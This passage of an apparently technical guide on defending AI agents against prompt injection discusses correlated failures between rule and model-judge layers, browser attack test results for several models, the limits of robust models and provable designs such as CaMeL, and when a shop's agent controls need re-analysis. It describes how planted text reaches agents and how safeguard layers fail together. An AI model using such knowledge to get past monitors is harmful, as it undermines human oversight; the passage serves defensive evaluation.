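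*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often layers fail together. The test used 1,119 proposed agent actions, including 560 that should be blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the other four were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
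| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P(both miss) / ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The pair of judges comes to ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers, while the rules and the judge come to about 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that included a judge from a third company, for which Yang had good records, were worth about 1.3 to 1.4 layers.

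Failures can coincide because models trained on similar data may have similar blind spots, and because some dangerous actions look harmless to almost any reader. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint failures to cases that were also hard for other layers, depending on how difficulty was measured. The data don't show what caused the rest.

An attacker can also deliberately make layers fail together. Nobody adapted an attack to the layers in Yang's test, but a determined attacker would keep looking for an action that passes both. If both layers read the same planted text, one message can influence both. A recipient limit doesn't depend on the message's text, so the wording can't affect it.

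Yang found no sign that the rules and the judges failed together, but the data were too limited to establish independence. The rules' good result also needs caution because some of the test cases had been used to tune or extend them. On a separate set of cases, mostly about cloud services and other subjects that the rules didn't target, they missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. Even if two layers fail independently, one that misses half of all attacks will let through about half of what the other misses.

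Improving one layer doesn't always improve the stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that any three of the judges had all let through.

Defences can also interfere with each other. *DefenseComposer* (2026) attributes most of the failures it audited on harmless tasks to interactions between defences. In the shop, for example, a program that cleans incoming mail might alter an order number, so the order search would find nothing. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defences made agents more likely to follow planted instructions, because the added material distracted the model. Its baseline model, Qwen-2.5-14B, is small and old, so the effect may be weaker in current models. Still, a team should test all its defences together, on both attacks and ordinary complaints.

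### Anthropic's browser test

Anthropic published a large test of combined safeguards in July 2026, in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The test had 129 browser scenarios in which the model always encountered an attack, with ten attempts at each. Ordinary code checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic ran the models alone and then in auto mode, with the input probes and the action classifier working together. Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with 110 scenarios. These are the results for models that reason before they answer:

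| Model and test | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios broken, model alone | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, July | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, July | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5, July | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5, July | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Fable 5, September | 6.04% | 0.09% | 18 of 110 | 1 of 110 |
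| Fable 5.1, September | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Opus 5, September | 2.09% | 0% | 7 of 110 | 0 of 110 |
| Sonnet 5, September | 0.28% | 0% | 2 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The result for Opus 4.8 is the most informative because the model alone failed to stop many attacks. About 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without the safeguards, and only one succeeded with them.

Anthropic writes that the two layers "fail independently", since one acts on data coming in and the other on actions going out. That is a good reason to expect fewer shared failures, especially as the classifier doesn't read the tool results that contain the attack. But the browser results only measure the layers together, so they can't confirm independence. For example, a combined miss rate of 0.25% could come from two independent layers that each miss about 5% of attacks, or from one layer that misses 0.25% and another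 that catches nothing.

Zero successes also leave room for some risk. If a share p of all such scenarios were vulnerable, the chance of finding none among 129 would be (1 − p)^129. Setting this to 5% gives the highest share that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to an attacker with ten attempts. The limit for September's 110 scenarios is about 2.7%. Counting all 1,290 July attempts separately would lower the July limit to 0.23%, which is misleading because ten attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

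The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. For the September version, testers developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then ran them on the newer ones. Nobody tuned the attacks to get past both safeguards, so the 2.3% doesn't cover someone who spends a month attacking one company's agent.

As in the coding tests, more attacks succeeded when the filter handed requests to older models. Of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 without auto mode in September, 21 came in sessions that an older model had taken over. About one in six attempts succeeded among the 11% that went to Opus 4.8, compared with fewer than one in 100 when Fable 5.1 answered. The only attack that beat auto mode in September also followed a switch to Opus 4.8, this time from Fable 5. Anthropic judged all the successful attacks to be low severity and is working on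 the problem.

### Whether a robust model is enough

Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who found Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" and was more excited by this than by its other test scores. The September results further support this view. Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker broke nearly every scenario, but it failed on all 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. If progress continues at this rate, the other layers may soon have very few attacks left to catch.

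For some agents, a model this good is probably enough without other controls. If the shop's assistant could only draft replies that staff then edited, one bad draft in several thousand would hardly justify a detector and its false alarms.

It is hard to show that a model will be as robust in deployment as it was in a test. Mythos 5 was among the best models in Gray Swan's July benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.6% of the time. In the browser test that month, 29.7% of single attempts against it succeeded. Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark but far better in the browser test. VentureBeat reported a larger gap for the older Opus 4.6. It resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when it operated a computer through the screen, the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 57.1%, even with safeguards.

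Fable 5.1's perfect record on 2,826 requests has a similar limitation. The filter had already sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, so Fable 5.1 never received many of those that most resembled hacking.

The Decoder reported that Opus 5 reached zero successful prompt injection attacks in browsers only when combined with protective software, though its headline said the model "may have solved" the problem. A team that read only the headline could turn off the software that the result depended on.

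### Whether a provable design is enough

The opposite view is that a good enough design makes a robust model unnecessary. In CaMeL, planted text can't add a tool call or put a value into a call where the policy forbids it. Unlike the protection from any detector, this guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes and however often they try.

This view is partly right, and a team that adopts such a design can drop some other controls. Scanning complaints for planted instructions helps much less when the planner never reads the complaints, and it still delays honest customers. The shop's five limits also work without recognising an attack.

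But the guarantee doesn't cover false values in permitted calls, such as a refund on false grounds. It also depends on correct labels, and overlooking one field, such as the delivery note, would weaken it without any sign of a fault.

The loss of function also matters. CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks in Zhang and Lu's tests. The shop could use a fixed plan for routine complaints and send unusual ones to staff. If it instead sent them to an assistant with an ordinary loop, that assistant would need the other controls, because an attacker could reach it by writing an unusual complaint.

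### When to redo the analysis

The shop's set of controls fits its current diagram, so any new tool, source or permission is a reason to revisit the table. The amount of work varies. A feed of product reviews would add three attacks to the tree, but all three end at exits the shop has already closed or limited, so the team mostly needs to check that the feed doesn't also send anything out.

Adding a tool can weaken the set of controls more. If the assistant could book courier collections and add a note for the driver, the note would be a fourth exit. The tree would then have 4 × 4 = 16 attacks, and the existing limits on exits would not apply to the four new attacks. The narrow order search would still protect other customers' records, but the current customer's details could leak through the note.

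New permissions are easy to overlook because they don't add a symbol to the diagram. Someone might widen the order search to produce a monthly sales report and forget to narrow it again. The recipient limit would then be the only control left, and a stranger's complaint could again make the agent retrieve other people's records.

Adding a second agent creates an attack route that isn't in the shop's table. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested defences on a system of six agents. Signing messages cut the success rate of injection between agents from 31% to 2.8%, and cleaning the text at each agent's boundary cut the rate for indirect injection from 43% to 9.5%. The two controls work on different routes, and neither blocked every attack on its route.

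Some changes happen outside the shop. The courier's site could start forwarding requests to other addresses, or the model's provider could release a new version. The team should rerun its tests after such a change, and the tests should also cover any older model that the provider substitutes when a filter blocks a request.
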